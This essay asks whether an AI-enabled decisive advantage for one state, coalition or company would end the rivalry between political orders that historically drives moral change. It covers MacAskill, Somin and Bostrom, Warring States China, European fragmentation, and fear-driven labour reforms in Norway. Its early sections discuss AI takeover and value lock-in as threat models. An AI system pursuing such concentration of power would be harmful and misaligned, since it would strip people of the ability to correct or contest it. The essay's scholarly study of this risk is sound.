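# Would an AI-Dominated World Under One Power End the Rivalry That Drives Moral Change?

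## The argument and the terms it uses

Some philosophers and political writers hold that rivalry between states, and between the ideologies they stand for, is a major cause of moral change, and that a world under one power would lose it. The worry predates computers. In 1795, Immanuel Kant already preferred a federation of free republics to a single monarchy over the whole earth. Artificial intelligence has revived the worry because it could put one power very far ahead. If AI systems come to do the research that improves AI, each advance could speed up the next, in what writers call an intelligence explosion, and whoever led at the start might soon be able to overcome every rival at will. The holder of such a lead, called a decisive advantage, could then choose the values that everyone else lives under, perhaps for good.

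The rivals are political orders. A political order is a state or bloc, such as the Soviet bloc or the Ottoman Empire, together with the ideology and institutions it uses to justify its rule. Moral change is a lasting shift in what a society permits, forbids or honours. The term doesn't imply approval, so it covers the introduction of slavery as well as its abolition.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

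1. Rivalry between political orders causes much moral change.
2. Enough of that change is correction to be worth keeping.
3. AI could give one actor a lasting decisive advantage.
4. Sources of change inside the winner's own order would not replace the lost rivalry.
5. The multipolar alternative, a world in which several AI powers can each resist the others, is not worse.

If all five premises hold, people who care about moral correction should not want anyone to win the AI race outright. Even someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only about a 33 percent chance. But the premises are not independent. A lead big enough to subdue foreign rivals would probably also help its holder subdue critics at home, so premises 3 and 4 are likely to be both true or both false. Premises 1 and 5 are in tension, because the fear of a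 rival that drives a government to treat its workers better also drives it to build weapons.

### Two modern statements

Ilya Somin, a law professor, makes the case without reference to AI in an essay against world government for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He favours a strong presumption for open borders and objects to a world state because nobody could leave it. States now compete for investment and skilled workers, which he argues rewards governments that find better policies and limits how heavily they can tax and regulate. A world government would have no other government to compete with or learn from. People under a bad government can now emigrate, and Somin thinks they choose more carefully than voters do because a move, unlike one vote among millions, will change their lives. A world state would also remove the example that freer societies set for people living under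 oppressive governments.

This last loss matters most in his worst case, a totalitarian world state. Somin argues that rival free societies have been the greatest threat to totalitarian regimes, because they may overthrow those regimes or unsettle their subjects. He adds, following the economist Bryan Caplan, that new technology could make a worldwide regime even harder to remove. He guesses that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far below half.

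His one calculation contains a mistake. He imagines a democratic world state with a 1 percent chance of falling into dictatorship each year, and gives the risk over a century as 37 percent. But 37 percent is roughly the chance that democracy survives the century (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), so the risk is about 63 percent. The correction strengthens his argument, but only for a reader who accepts the 1 percent figure, which he invented, and the assumption that it stays constant for a hundred years.

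On premise 4, Somin concedes that a federal world state might preserve some diversity, that its voters could throw out a bad government, and that it might even open borders that nation-states now keep shut. But he doubts that federal limits would last, since central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time. His case for premise 2 is also weaker than it looks, because much of the competition he praises is economic. For example, he opposes a 15 percent global minimum tax on multinational firms because it would suppress competition between tax systems. Readers who think tax competition leaves public services short of money will conclude that the competition he praises also does harm.

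The AI version of the argument comes from *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay the philosopher William MacAskill published in August 2025 with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill is answering people who think that, short of extinction, nothing done today will matter in the very long run because later events will erase its effects. He grants that history so far has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette ball, which is unpredictable until it settles in a slot. Part of the flux comes from competition among people, firms, countries and ideologies, which a global concentration of power might end. Even without a dictator, a world government or a single country without serious rivals would escape a pressure that has historically forced institutions to change. MacAskill thinks moral progress also often depends on open debate, and a dictator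 would never have to hear an opposing view.

He also explains how one actor might get there. The path starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and leads to superintelligence, which far exceeds them. MacAskill expects growth in capability to keep speeding up, so that a small lead becomes decisive. For example, suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart. While capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Once it doubles every month, the six-month lead amounts to six doublings, which makes the leader 64 times as capable. Premise 3 depends on whether a lead that large would let a country disarm a nuclear power, which this example doesn't settle.

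MacAskill qualifies the argument in two ways. Concentrated power makes a permanent outcome more likely but does not guarantee it, because a dictator might later give up power, or reflect and change course. Moral change could also stop in a world of several powers. If defending territory became much easier than taking it, a condition known as defence-dominance, the same regimes might hold the same territory indefinitely.

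### How much dominance would end rivalry

The literature uses several terms for dominance, and the differences between them matter here. Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one actor is far stronger than any rival, though rivals may still exist. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) uses the word only for material resources and keeps "hegemony" and "empire" for political influence. By its figures, the United States accounted for roughly a quarter of world output in 2006 and 46 percent of world military spending.

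Those resources did not give the United States control over other states. That same year, North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon against American wishes. In *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article on whether unipolarity brings peace, Monteiro counts eight nuclear states besides the United States, each with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He would call the leading state a hegemon only if it could control how all the others behave abroad. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, for whichever state, coalition or company dominates a unipolar world. Their usage suits an argument in which the winner might be a company.

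A singleton is much stronger than a unipolar power. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The United States of 2006 was a unipolar power but far from a singleton, since it could not tax China or redraw Russia's borders.

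Bostrom's term "singleton" covers many kinds of ruler, including a democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a superintelligent machine. In his broad sense, it also covers a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. A singleton has no outside rivals by definition, but it may contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, and a good one might deliberately preserve different societies within it. Bostrom also lists things a singleton could do that rivals cannot, starting with ending dangerous arms races. These advantages count against premise 5 and are one reason sensible people might want the outcome Somin fears.

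Lock-in is a separate idea from either. It is an event after which the range of values or institutions that could prevail in the long run is much smaller than before. MacAskill takes the definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who describe it as a large fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out. Change can continue after lock-in. If either the United States or China came to dominate after superintelligence, its system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries, but the outcome of the race could still have ruled out most of the futures that were possible before it. Lock-in can also happen gradually. Rulers secure for ten years could use that time to secure their power for twenty more, and use those twenty to prepare for another forty, with AI-run institutions among their tools.

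### Six channels

Bostrom also gave an early list of the safeguards that a bad singleton would lack. When one state among many stagnates or ruins its economy, other states may overtake or invade it. Some of its people may leave, foreign technology eventually reaches it, and reformers can point to a society that does better. Somin's list is much the same, and in both lists the better society corrects the worse one. Rivalry can also change the freer and richer society, and a rival whom nobody admires may still frighten or embarrass a government into reform. With these effects included, rivalry can change values through six channels.

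| Channel | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | One order defeats another and replaces its rules | The Allies overthrew Nazi Germany |
| Emulation | A government copies a rival in order to match its strength | Meiji Japan adopted Western-style conscription and law codes, and ended the privileges of the samurai |
| Competition for legitimacy | An order improves its conduct because third parties are comparing it with a rival | American officials in the 1950s feared that segregated schools helped Soviet propaganda |
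| Fear of revolution | Rulers grant reforms so that their own people will not follow a rival's lead | Several European governments enacted the eight-hour day soon after the Russian Revolution |
| Exit | People leave for a better order | Millions of migrants escaped oppressive governments by moving to the United States |
| A living alternative | People see that another order works and demand the same at home | The West's example helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe |

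Emulation and the living alternative look alike, but rulers do the copying in one and subjects make the demands in the other.

Closing these channels takes different degrees of dominance. A small, weak country cannot conquer anybody, but it can take in refugees and show that people live decently under other rules, so exit and example might last a long time under mere unipolarity. A singleton closes conquest completely, and leaves exit and example only to the extent that it permits real differences between its regions. Fear of revolution is the hardest channel to place, because people can rebel without a foreign model. Premise 4 partly concerns how often they succeed without one.

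### Change, progress and correction

If a conqueror abolishes a cruel custom because it interferes with tax collection, the result is moral change and, by most standards, an improvement, but whether it is moral progress is disputed. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) give the example of an architect who alters a design at random and happens to end up with a better house, and say nobody would call that progress. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *What Is Moral Progress?*, also deny that every morally better change is progress in the strict sense, which they tie to people's moral capacities. Premise 2 needs only the looser sense, in which progress is any change that is an improvement by a standard the writer states. The strict sense is still useful because a society that improved by luck has no particular reason to expect the next change to be an improvement.

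The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes two camps that judge moral correction by different standards. Moral realists believe in moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and they see correction as discovering those truths. On this view, a society that kept slaves was mistaken, like the astronomers who put the earth at the centre, and later discovered its mistake. Pragmatists do without such truths and treat morality as a set of tools for living together, so for them a society corrects itself when it finds a problem in its present arrangements and solves it. The pragmatist Philip Kitcher speaks of "progress from" a bad situation rather than "progress to" a fixed goal. He proposes to test a solution by asking whether everyone affected would endorse it in a well-informed and mutually sympathetic discussion.

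A moral realist can value rivalry as a source of evidence. Michael Huemer argues that many societies have moved towards liberal values over recent centuries, and that the best explanation is that those values are true. This convergence is good evidence only if the societies reached those values more or less independently. If a hegemon had spread its own values everywhere, universal agreement would be evidence only of the hegemon's reach. Premise 1 raises the same problem for Huemer, since liberal values may have spread because liberal states were rich and won wars. Nathan Cofnas makes a related objection, explaining the convergence by self-interest and its long-run effects, though Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, identifies a gap in that explanation.

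Pragmatists treat contest as the method of moral progress. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes to judge a moral change by the process that produced it, without assuming the right answer in advance. A change deserves more trust if it came from reducing bias or from "experiments in living", in which people try out a norm and learn from the results. The end of slavery set off many such experiments. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines the free-labour regimes that followed it in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people's struggles over the terms of their work changed what others understood by freedom. She thinks that moral blindness usually grows out of unaccountable power, and that better arguments seldom cure it without protest or resistance. A hegemon with a decisive advantage would be accountable to almost no one.

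Neither line of thought fully supports premise 4. Two of Anderson's main cases, British abolitionism and the American civil rights movement, were campaigns by people within a country against its own laws. They are good evidence that contest matters, but much weaker evidence that it has to take place between states. A realist who believes, with Peter Singer, that impartial reasoning can reach moral truth might even prefer a calm and tolerant singleton to a world of frightened rivals. A hegemon that did not believe in moral truth and liked its own values would have little reason to welcome correction by anyone. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse see little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to converge if there is no moral truth. They turn to trade and compromise between people with different values.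 This is a separate reason to preserve several parties, since nobody needs to bargain with people who have no power.

### Where the evidence lies

The classic test of premise 1 is the contrast between Europe, long divided among rival states, and a unified China. The Soviet challenge to the West is a more recent test. It also bears on premise 2, because most people now count the changes linked to it, such as school desegregation and the eight-hour day, as improvements. The spread of farming challenges premise 2, because it shows that a way of life can displace its rivals for reasons unrelated to moral merit.

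The nearest precedent for premise 3 is the brief American atomic monopoly after 1945. Britain's dominance at sea and America's position after 1991 are relevant to premise 4, since moral change in those periods either slowed or came from other sources. Neither country was close to being a singleton, so testing the premise in the extreme case requires a thought experiment about a constitution enforced by AI. The evidence for premise 5, which concerns the harm done by rivalry between AI powers, comes from the AI race of 2025 and 2026. Plans for keeping moral disagreement alive without a race are also relevant to premise 5, because if one of them could work, nobody would have to choose between a single winner and a dangerous contest.

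## Divided Europe and unified China

After the western Roman Empire fell, no ruler controlled most of Europe for long. China broke apart several times, but a single court ruled most of it for long stretches of the past two thousand years. Since the eighteenth century, European writers have used this contrast to argue that neighbouring rivals keep a society improving and that a society without them stagnates. This contrast is the oldest evidence for premise 1. Modern economic historians still use mechanisms that David Hume, Edward Gibbon, Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill described. The four disagreed, however, and one of their disagreements bears directly on premise 4.

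### Why rival neighbours might help

In *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences* (1742), Hume argues that nothing favours learning and refined manners more than a group of independent neighbouring states linked by trade and diplomacy. He calls the rivalry among such states an obvious source of improvement, but puts more weight on the limits that small territories place on the power of rulers and the authority of famous thinkers. In a small state everyone soon hears of an act of oppression, and the anger spreads. In a large one each act affects some distant part, most people never notice, and no discontented province knows whether the others would join a revolt.

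Intellectual authority also weakens at borders, because jealous neighbours are slow to adopt one another's opinions. The French embraced Descartes's philosophy, but other nations found its weak points. Newton's theory faced its toughest scrutiny outside England. Hume thought that in China a shared language and law spread Confucius's authority throughout the empire, and that later generations did not dare to dispute it.

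On this account, a belief that wins over rival nations has passed a test that a belief spread by one government has not. Huemer's argument from convergence depends on beliefs being tested independently in this way. Most of Hume's examples come from science and philosophy, however. One slight moral example in the essay is that the English had become ashamed of their indecent theatre by comparing it with French theatre. Hume gives a weightier example elsewhere in his *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, where he writes that people had thought religious toleration incompatible with good government until the Dutch Republic set the example. The existence of a tolerant, well-governed country disproved that belief, which no argument had done.

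Kant believed that rivalry also makes rulers treat their subjects better. In his 1786 essay on the beginnings of human history, he argued that a government afraid of war needs wealth, and that people produce wealth only if they have some freedom. He thought China had no freedom left because it had no powerful enemy to fear.

Hume had started from the same fact and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In a footnote, he says that because China had no dangerous neighbours except the Tartars, it neglected its army, which was too weak to put down a general uprising in so populous a country. The people therefore always held military power, and the emperor had to keep his governors under general laws to avoid rebellion. Hume suggests that such a monarchy might be the best of all governments if it could defend itself against foreigners. Both men knew China only at second hand, so neither passage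 is good evidence about Chinese government. But Hume's footnote describes how a state without rivals could be restrained from within, contrary to premise 4. His mechanism works only while rulers depend on soldiers drawn from the people, so it would not restrain a hegemon whose weapons needed no soldiers.

In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant rejects a universal monarchy, although he concedes that a world of separate states is a state of war. He argues that laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that stifled "the seeds of the good" and then fell into anarchy. The collapse he predicts depends on the difficulty of governing distant places. A government that could watch every district as closely as its own capital would not have that difficulty.

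He did not admire rivalry for its own sake either. He admits that the differences of language and religion that keep peoples apart also bring hatred and pretexts for war. He expected civilisation to turn this rivalry into a peace maintained by an equilibrium of powers "in liveliest competition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* explains that his ultimate ideal was a world republic, and that the federation he proposed was only the nearest practicable thing to it.

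Gibbon, by contrast, published his reflections in 1781 to ask whether new barbarians could do to Europe what the old ones had done to Rome, as Woudhuysen (2018) notes in *Gibbon among the Barbarians*. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, Gibbon counts twelve kingdoms, three commonwealths and many smaller states in Europe. Under the late empire, the happiness of a hundred million people had depended on the merit of one or two rulers, who might be children. When power is divided among many rulers, he argues, a foolish one does limited damage. Gibbon adds that fear and shame before their neighbours restrain tyrants, and that Europe's monarchies had absorbed principles of freedom, or at least of moderation.

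Gibbon also describes Europe's wars as "temperate and undecisive contests" that exercise armies without destroying anyone. Eleven years later revolutionary France went to war with its neighbours, and by 1815 the fighting had killed several million people. The restraint he praised was a feature of his century, and a system of rival states did not guarantee it.

Mill's version is the least suited to an argument about states. In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he defends individuality against custom and uses China as a warning. Mill says the Chinese had excellent early customs and an admirable system for impressing them on every mind and promoting those who absorbed them best. As a result, he claims, they had stood still for thousands of years. He argues that Europe avoided this because its individuals, classes and nations were so unlike one another. Each would gladly have made the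 others follow its own way, but these attempts seldom succeeded for long, and in time each accepted the good things the others offered.

States are only part of this diversity. Mill feared that Europe would become "another China" even if its states remained separate, because schooling, commerce, easier travel and public opinion were making people alike. He also writes that even despotism does not produce its worst effects while individuality survives under it. Someone who agrees with Mill could therefore accept a singleton that protected eccentrics and reject a world of rival powers that each enforced conformity. His history of China is poor, since the country had changed a great deal. When he published his remark that any further improvement of the Chinese would have to come from foreigners, Britain and France were fighting the Second Opium War against China.

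### From the Hundred Schools to Confucian orthodoxy

China's history is a better test of the argument than the comparison with Europe, because the country passed from rivalry to unity and people recorded what they argued about before and after. The Zhou kings lost control of their vassals in the eighth century BC. By the Warring States period, usually dated from 475 to 221 BC, seven large states were fighting for survival. Rulers at risk of conquest were willing to hear anyone with a plan, and advisers travelled from court to court looking for employers. The kings of Qi paid scholars of different persuasions to live and argue at their capital.

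Later writers called the result the Hundred Schools of Thought. Confucians taught self-cultivation, respect for parents and obedience to rulers, and held that a person's duties to others depended on their relationship. Mohists, their main rivals at the time, wanted people to care about others as much as about themselves and to do whatever benefited the most people. They condemned luxury and wars of aggression. Legalists thought people were selfish and proposed to govern them with heavy punishments under a strong military state. These schools argued about how to live and govern, so they support premise 1 more directly than anything in the history of European technology.

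But the rivalry that produced these ideas also favored the ones that helped states win wars. The western state of Qin adopted Legalism under Shang Yang, an adviser who had come from another state in search of a patron. He rewarded soldiers for the enemies they killed and made households answerable for one another's crimes. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC. Gibbon thought that barbarians who mastered the science of war would have to improve in the arts of peace as well. Qin did become very good at administration, but few people today would call its treatment of its subjects an improvement. The spread of farming raises the same problem on a larger scale.

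The suppression followed in 213 BC when, according to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, the chancellor Li Si persuaded the emperor to have private copies of the classics and of the rival schools' writings burned. Officials of the court academy could keep theirs, and books on medicine, divination and farming were exempt. Li Si was himself an immigrant from the conquered state of Chu. In 237 BC, he had talked Qin's king out of expelling foreign-born advisers by arguing that Qin owed its strength to them. Qin still had competitors then, and Li Si no longer needed that argument once no other courts remained.

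The exemption for useful books shows that a unifier can silence argument about values while leaving technical knowledge alone. Technical progress is therefore a poor measure of whether moral debate survives.

The Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years after its victory, and its Legalist orthodoxy fell with it. The first rulers of the Han dynasty, which replaced it, were fairly eclectic. Under Emperor Wu, who came to the throne in 141 BC, the court reserved its official teaching posts for experts in the five Confucian classics and founded an academy to train future officials in them. The Han state kept many of Qin's administrative methods, so officials changed what they professed more than how they governed. The Mohists, known for helping small states defend besieged cities, disappeared as an organised movement because a unified empire had little need for that help. Patronage probably did more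 than Qin's book burning to weaken the rival schools, since ambitious men now had only one employer worth studying for.

William MacAskill opens his discussion of value lock-in in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) with this story. He uses it as a precedent for a lively contest of moral views ending in the long dominance of one. The video makers A Happier World, in a script based on the book, tell the simplest version of the story, in which Confucianism won and every dynasty embraced it until the last one ended in 1912.

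China's history is good evidence that the values of the school that wins a contest of ideas can last two thousand years. It is weaker evidence that moral change then stops. Buddhism arrived from abroad and won millions of followers, and twelfth-century Confucians responded with doctrines that Han scholars would hardly have recognised. These changes are compatible with lock-in in MacAskill's sense, and Mohists never got another chance to govern. But chance may explain the Mohists' defeat as well as unity does. If a different state had won in 221 BC, or the Qin dynasty had lasted a century, another school might have been dominant for those two thousand years.

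### What the modern studies measure

In *Escape from Rome*, Walter Scheidel (2019) tracks, over two millennia, the share of each region's population that lived under its largest state. Rome at its height ruled roughly four-fifths of Europe's population, and no later state came near that figure, whereas large empires formed repeatedly in East Asia. Scheidel then examines moments when an empire might have returned to Europe, from Justinian's reconquests in the sixth century to Napoleon, and usually finds that a great deal of history would have had to go differently for it to succeed. He concludes that Europe's lasting division made modern economic growth possible, because nobody could block innovation everywhere when power was split among competing states and the towns, churches and assemblies within them. The population figures show that Europe stayed divided, but the claim about growth rests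 on comparison and on judgement about histories that never happened.

In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng (2018) built a mathematical model to explain the difference between the two regions. China faced one severe threat, from the horsemen of the northern steppe, and a single large state could best defend against it. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, so no one centre could defend the whole. The model predicts that a unified empire will tax its people less in peacetime, and that its population will grow faster but suffer worse collapses when defence fails. The economists found these predictions consistent with records of wars, capital cities, taxes and population.

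The result on taxes counts against Somin's claim that competition between governments limits taxation. Europe's competing states taxed more heavily than China did, largely to pay for wars against each other. Competition for taxpayers may lower taxes where people can move and governments are at peace, but military competition raised them in Europe. The finding on collapses fits Gibbon's view better, since on a continent of many states the collapse of one need not bring down the rest.

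In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama, Youhong Lin and Sng tested the old idea, which Hume also held, that seas and mountains divided Europe. They split the map into small hexagonal cells, started each cell as an independent state, and simulated centuries of conquest in which rough terrain makes victory harder. In the simulations, China usually unified and Europe usually did not. Terrain alone was enough to produce this difference, but it was not necessary, because the large area of fertile land in northern China produced it too.

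Both quantitative papers mainly explain why Europe stayed divided, and neither measures moral change. They still help defend premise 1 against the objection that Europeans were freer and more inventive to begin with, and that their character led to the continent's division. That objection is much weaker if geography and outside threats caused the division. It still has some force because the coasts and mountains that divided Europe also affected its trade and farming, so they could have changed its values in ways that didn't depend on division.

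### Dissidents who could leave

Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) gives the best account of exit. Early modern Europe had many governments but one community of scholars, who wrote to each other across borders, at first mostly in Latin. A thinker in trouble at home could find a protector elsewhere, and rulers competed for famous minds. No censor could suppress a book everywhere, because some other prince or printer would see an advantage in it. Galileo was under house arrest near Florence when a Dutch firm published his last great work in 1638. Mokyr's method is historical narrative, and his main subject is the growth of useful knowledge.

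Some of the people who moved between European states were moral thinkers. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant, left for Rotterdam in 1681 and argued there that a society of atheists could be decent and that even a mistaken conscience deserves toleration. John Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* while hiding in the Dutch Republic from the English government. In China, Li Zhi, an official turned critic, ridiculed conventional Confucians and denied that women were less able than men to understand the truth. The Ming court arrested him in 1602 and ordered his books burned, and he killed himself in prison. One can't infer much from three lives, but they show how crossing a border could protect a dissenting thinker.

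Gibbon had noticed the same thing about Rome. An exile from the capital was still inside the empire and could not cross the surrounding land and sea without being caught, so "it was impossible to fly". Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon gloomily observed that in a unified empire like the Roman* connects the passage to E. L. Jones, who argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that free institutions grew in Europe because states had to compete to attract and keep labour and capital.

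Exit to a rival state was hardest for the people who had most to gain from moral correction. Philosophers and merchants could move far more easily than serfs, and enslaved people could hardly move at all. Exit also helped ideas spread whether they were good or bad. Shang Yang moved between states as Locke did, and he took Legalism to Qin, the state that applied it most fully.

### The moral record

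Most of the evidence for the European half of the comparison concerns science, technology and wealth. Wealth might change morals, since rich societies can afford schools and hospitals and may find it easier to act on their scruples, but that is a separate claim, and it would apply equally to a rich singleton. The moral record of divided Europe has to be judged directly, and it is very mixed.

Europe's religious history shows both the benefits and the harms of political division. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let each prince of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and gave subjects who disagreed a legal right to sell up and leave. It did not prevent the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618 and killed several million people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his treatise on monarchy, Dante had argued three centuries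 earlier that humanity can develop its intellect only in peace, and that only a universal ruler can keep the peace. Defenders of the European system reply that toleration grew out of the stalemate, because no side could win and so each learned to live with the others.

Colonial slavery is harder to defend. Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands, England and France competed for colonies and for the trade that supplied them, and slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships. The Dutch Republic, Hume's model of toleration, carried about half a million of them. Rivalry also protected the slave trade once people began to attack it, because British defenders warned that France would take over whatever Britain gave up. Kant condemned the commercial states for their conquests in America, Africa and Asia, though his own theory relied on the competition that drove those conquests.

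Defenders of fragmentation can answer that political unity did not end slavery. Rome held enormous numbers of slaves for centuries without producing an abolitionist movement, and the movements that ended the Atlantic trade arose in the divided West. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames slavery on fragmentation alone, but it does not show whether rivalry between states contributed much to abolition.

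Unified China made moral changes without a foreign rival to prompt them. The usurper Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves in AD 9, and in the 1720s the Yongzheng emperor removed the legal stigma from several groups of hereditary outcasts. These reforms show that a ruler without equals can correct an injustice. But each depended on one man's decision, and Wang Mang dropped his ban after three years.

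Footbinding, which Mill used as an image of what conformity does to character, allows a closer comparison because the practice existed both before and after China faced serious foreign competition. The Qing dynasty banned it in the 1660s but gave up within a few years. In 1898, after a series of military defeats, the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that the custom made China look ridiculous to foreigners, and within a few decades it had largely collapsed. Kwame Anthony Appiah (2010), in *The Honor Code*, attributes much of the change to wounded national honour. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates (2017), in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, prefer an economic explanation based on interviews with elderly village women. They argue that binding kept girls sitting at handwork such as spinning, and that factory-made cloth then made this work worthless. Both causes could have operated, and foreign competition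 contributed to each. This is better evidence for premise 1 than the history of European science is.

The remaining difficulty is that other divided regions did not follow Europe's path. India and Southeast Asia had many competing states for most of their history, and China itself was divided for most of the period between AD 220 and 589. Mokyr answers that division helps only when a shared culture lets ideas and people cross borders. Scheidel adds that the states must be durable and face organised interests at home. Hume had already made trade and communication between neighbouring states a condition. These conditions are plausible, but scholars drew them largely from Europe, the case they are meant to explain, so Europe cannot serve as an independent test.

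Hume adds that a nation may suffer from importing its neighbours' arts "in too great perfection", because young artists who see that they cannot compete stop trying. He blamed Italian paintings for the poor state of English painting. If he was right, rivals must be fairly close in ability to improve one another, and a power with a large enough lead could end emulation without conquering anybody.

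## The Soviet challenge, the eight-hour day and school desegregation

Few Western governments ever wanted to emulate the Soviet Union, which was poorer and more harshly ruled than their own countries. Some historians and political scientists nevertheless credit it with two changes inside capitalist states. After 1917, governments that feared a revolution at home shortened the working day and expanded sickness and unemployment benefits. After 1945, American officials competing with Moscow for friends in Asia, Africa and Latin America urged the Supreme Court to rule against racial segregation in schools. These episodes support premise 1 more directly than early modern Europe does, because people in power wrote at the time that the Soviet Union was one of their reasons.

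### Concessions as a lesser evil

In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen (2022) explain how fear of revolution can change policy. They assume that wealthy and powerful people dislike paying for workers' benefits and giving up control of their factories. These elites may still accept both if refusing could bring on a revolution, in which they would lose far more.

An angry movement poses this kind of threat only if it has the means to act, such as unions that can stop the railways, and believes in revolution. People in power must also see signs of both. These signs are hard to read, since moderate unions may pretend to be dangerous to win more, and frightened politicians tend to judge their own country by the latest upheaval abroad. The Communist International, or Comintern, which the Bolsheviks founded in 1919 to guide revolutionaries in other countries, made the threat more credible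 in every respect. It gave foreign parties money and advice, drew them towards revolution, and left their governments in little doubt about the parties' aims.

A threatened government can repress its opponents, make concessions, or do both. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that rulers need to share political power, above all by extending the vote, because nobody will trust a promise of benefits that rulers can cancel once the danger has passed. Rasmussen and Knutsen think that a programme already in operation can be credible without any change in who votes. Unlike with a promise, the state has already paid to set the programme up, and the people who receive its benefits will notice at once if anyone tries to take them away. Their theory therefore predicts that only reforms already in force will survive when the fear fades.

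### Norway, 1915 to 1924

Rasmussen and Knutsen admit that they chose Norway partly because they could read its archives. Norway also suited the study because it was neutral in the First World War, so its reforms were not a reward to workers who had fought.

In 1915 the Norwegian parliament rejected an eight-hour day by seventy votes to twenty. It adopted a ten-hour day instead, exempted major industries, and delayed the start until 1920. The employers' federation opposed any legal limit. After the Bolshevik Revolution, radicals led by Martin Tranmæl organised councils of workers and soldiers, and in 1918 they took control of the Labour Party from colleagues who wanted to work through parliament. The party joined the Comintern the next year, and after a Comintern meeting in 1920 Einar Gerhardsen, a future prime minister, smuggled emeralds in toothpaste tubes.

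Historians disagree about whether the party would have attempted a revolution. Some of its leaders worked on plans for taking power in November 1918 and then dropped them, and the movement had very few weapons. But the theory only requires that people in power believed in the danger, and the evidence that they did is strong. The Liberal prime minister, Gunnar Knudsen, set up a secret security commission. The army prepared units that excluded recruits from the lower classes, with perhaps 8,500 troops and another 4,500 in support. In 1920 Knudsen's Conservative successor, Otto Halvorsen, told his party's members of parliament who should govern if revolutionaries removed the cabinet. His list included a senior civil servant in the finance department and Knudsen, a political opponent.

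The best evidence about motive comes from the employers. In January 1919 the head of their federation, Lars Rasmussen, told his board that they would once have fought the demand for an eight-hour day as hard as they could. He now feared that workers would seize power if employers held out, and he wanted to give up some old principles to "save that which can be saved". The board kept its minutes secret and meant to destroy them, so his words were not meant for the unions.

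Parliament passed an eight-hour law by acclamation that summer. The 1918 election can't explain the reversal, because thirty-one members who had voted against an eight-hour bill in 1918 were still in parliament. The law was costly for employers, because it forbade them to cut daily pay and two-thirds of unionised workers had been working 54 hours a week or more. The social affairs minister told parliament that capital should be the servant of labour and not its master, which sounds like a change of heart, but the federation's private minutes suggest that employers had not changed their views.

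By 1923 the fear had gone, and the fate of the reforms fits the theory well. Parliament kept the eight-hour law and the proportional voting system that it had adopted in 1919, partly to draw moderate socialists back to elections. It stopped funding a commission on public ownership of industry, which the Conservatives had supported until 1922. In 1923 it agreed on how to pay for old-age pensions but did not vote to introduce them. A Labour government introduced them in 1936. The Conservative manifesto of 1918 had promised to settle the question of workers' co-ownership, but by 1924 the party had dropped the subject.

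One weakness of the case is that the unions lost ordinary bargaining power over the same years. Membership fell, and when employers defeated a big strike in 1922, they cut paid leave from fourteen days to eight. Employers who no longer feared strikes would have become less generous even if nobody had ever expected a revolution. Rasmussen and Knutsen also say they have no direct evidence that fear explains another 1919 reform, which gave the vote to people on poor relief.

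The idea of the eight-hour day also predated the Soviet example. Socialists had demanded it since the 1860s, and a Norwegian commission proposed it in 1885. After 1917, refusing it became riskier. Johan Nygaardsvold, the Labour member who later introduced the pensions, complained during the 1919 debate that parliament had voted down every such proposal as long as workers put no force behind it.

### The Comintern's guest list

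To find out whether Norway was typical, Rasmussen and Knutsen measured fear of revolution in many countries using the invitations that Leon Trotsky sent out in January 1919 for the Comintern's founding congress. The Bolsheviks excluded moderate socialists, so an invitation meant that experts on revolution believed a country had serious revolutionaries, and it gave that country's government reason to worry. As checks, Rasmussen and Knutsen looked at which countries had voting delegates at the congress and which had councils of workers or soldiers.

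Their main outcome is the legal working week for men in industry, beyond which overtime rules apply. They also counted the redistributive programmes that covered industrial workers against risks such as sickness, old age and unemployment, and recorded how long benefits lasted in 1925. Most of their main estimates, shown in the table, adjust for each country's income and population. Those based on data over time also adjust for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in a given year.

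| Outcome | Countries with an invitation, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Legal working week in 1919 | 11.4 hours shorter |
| Legal working week, data up to 1925 | 10.8 hours shorter |
| Legal working week, data up to 1988 | 7.5 hours shorter |
| Chance of a law in 1919 that cut hours | 41 percentage points higher |
| Programmes covering industrial workers, data up to 1925 | 1.5 to 2.4 more |
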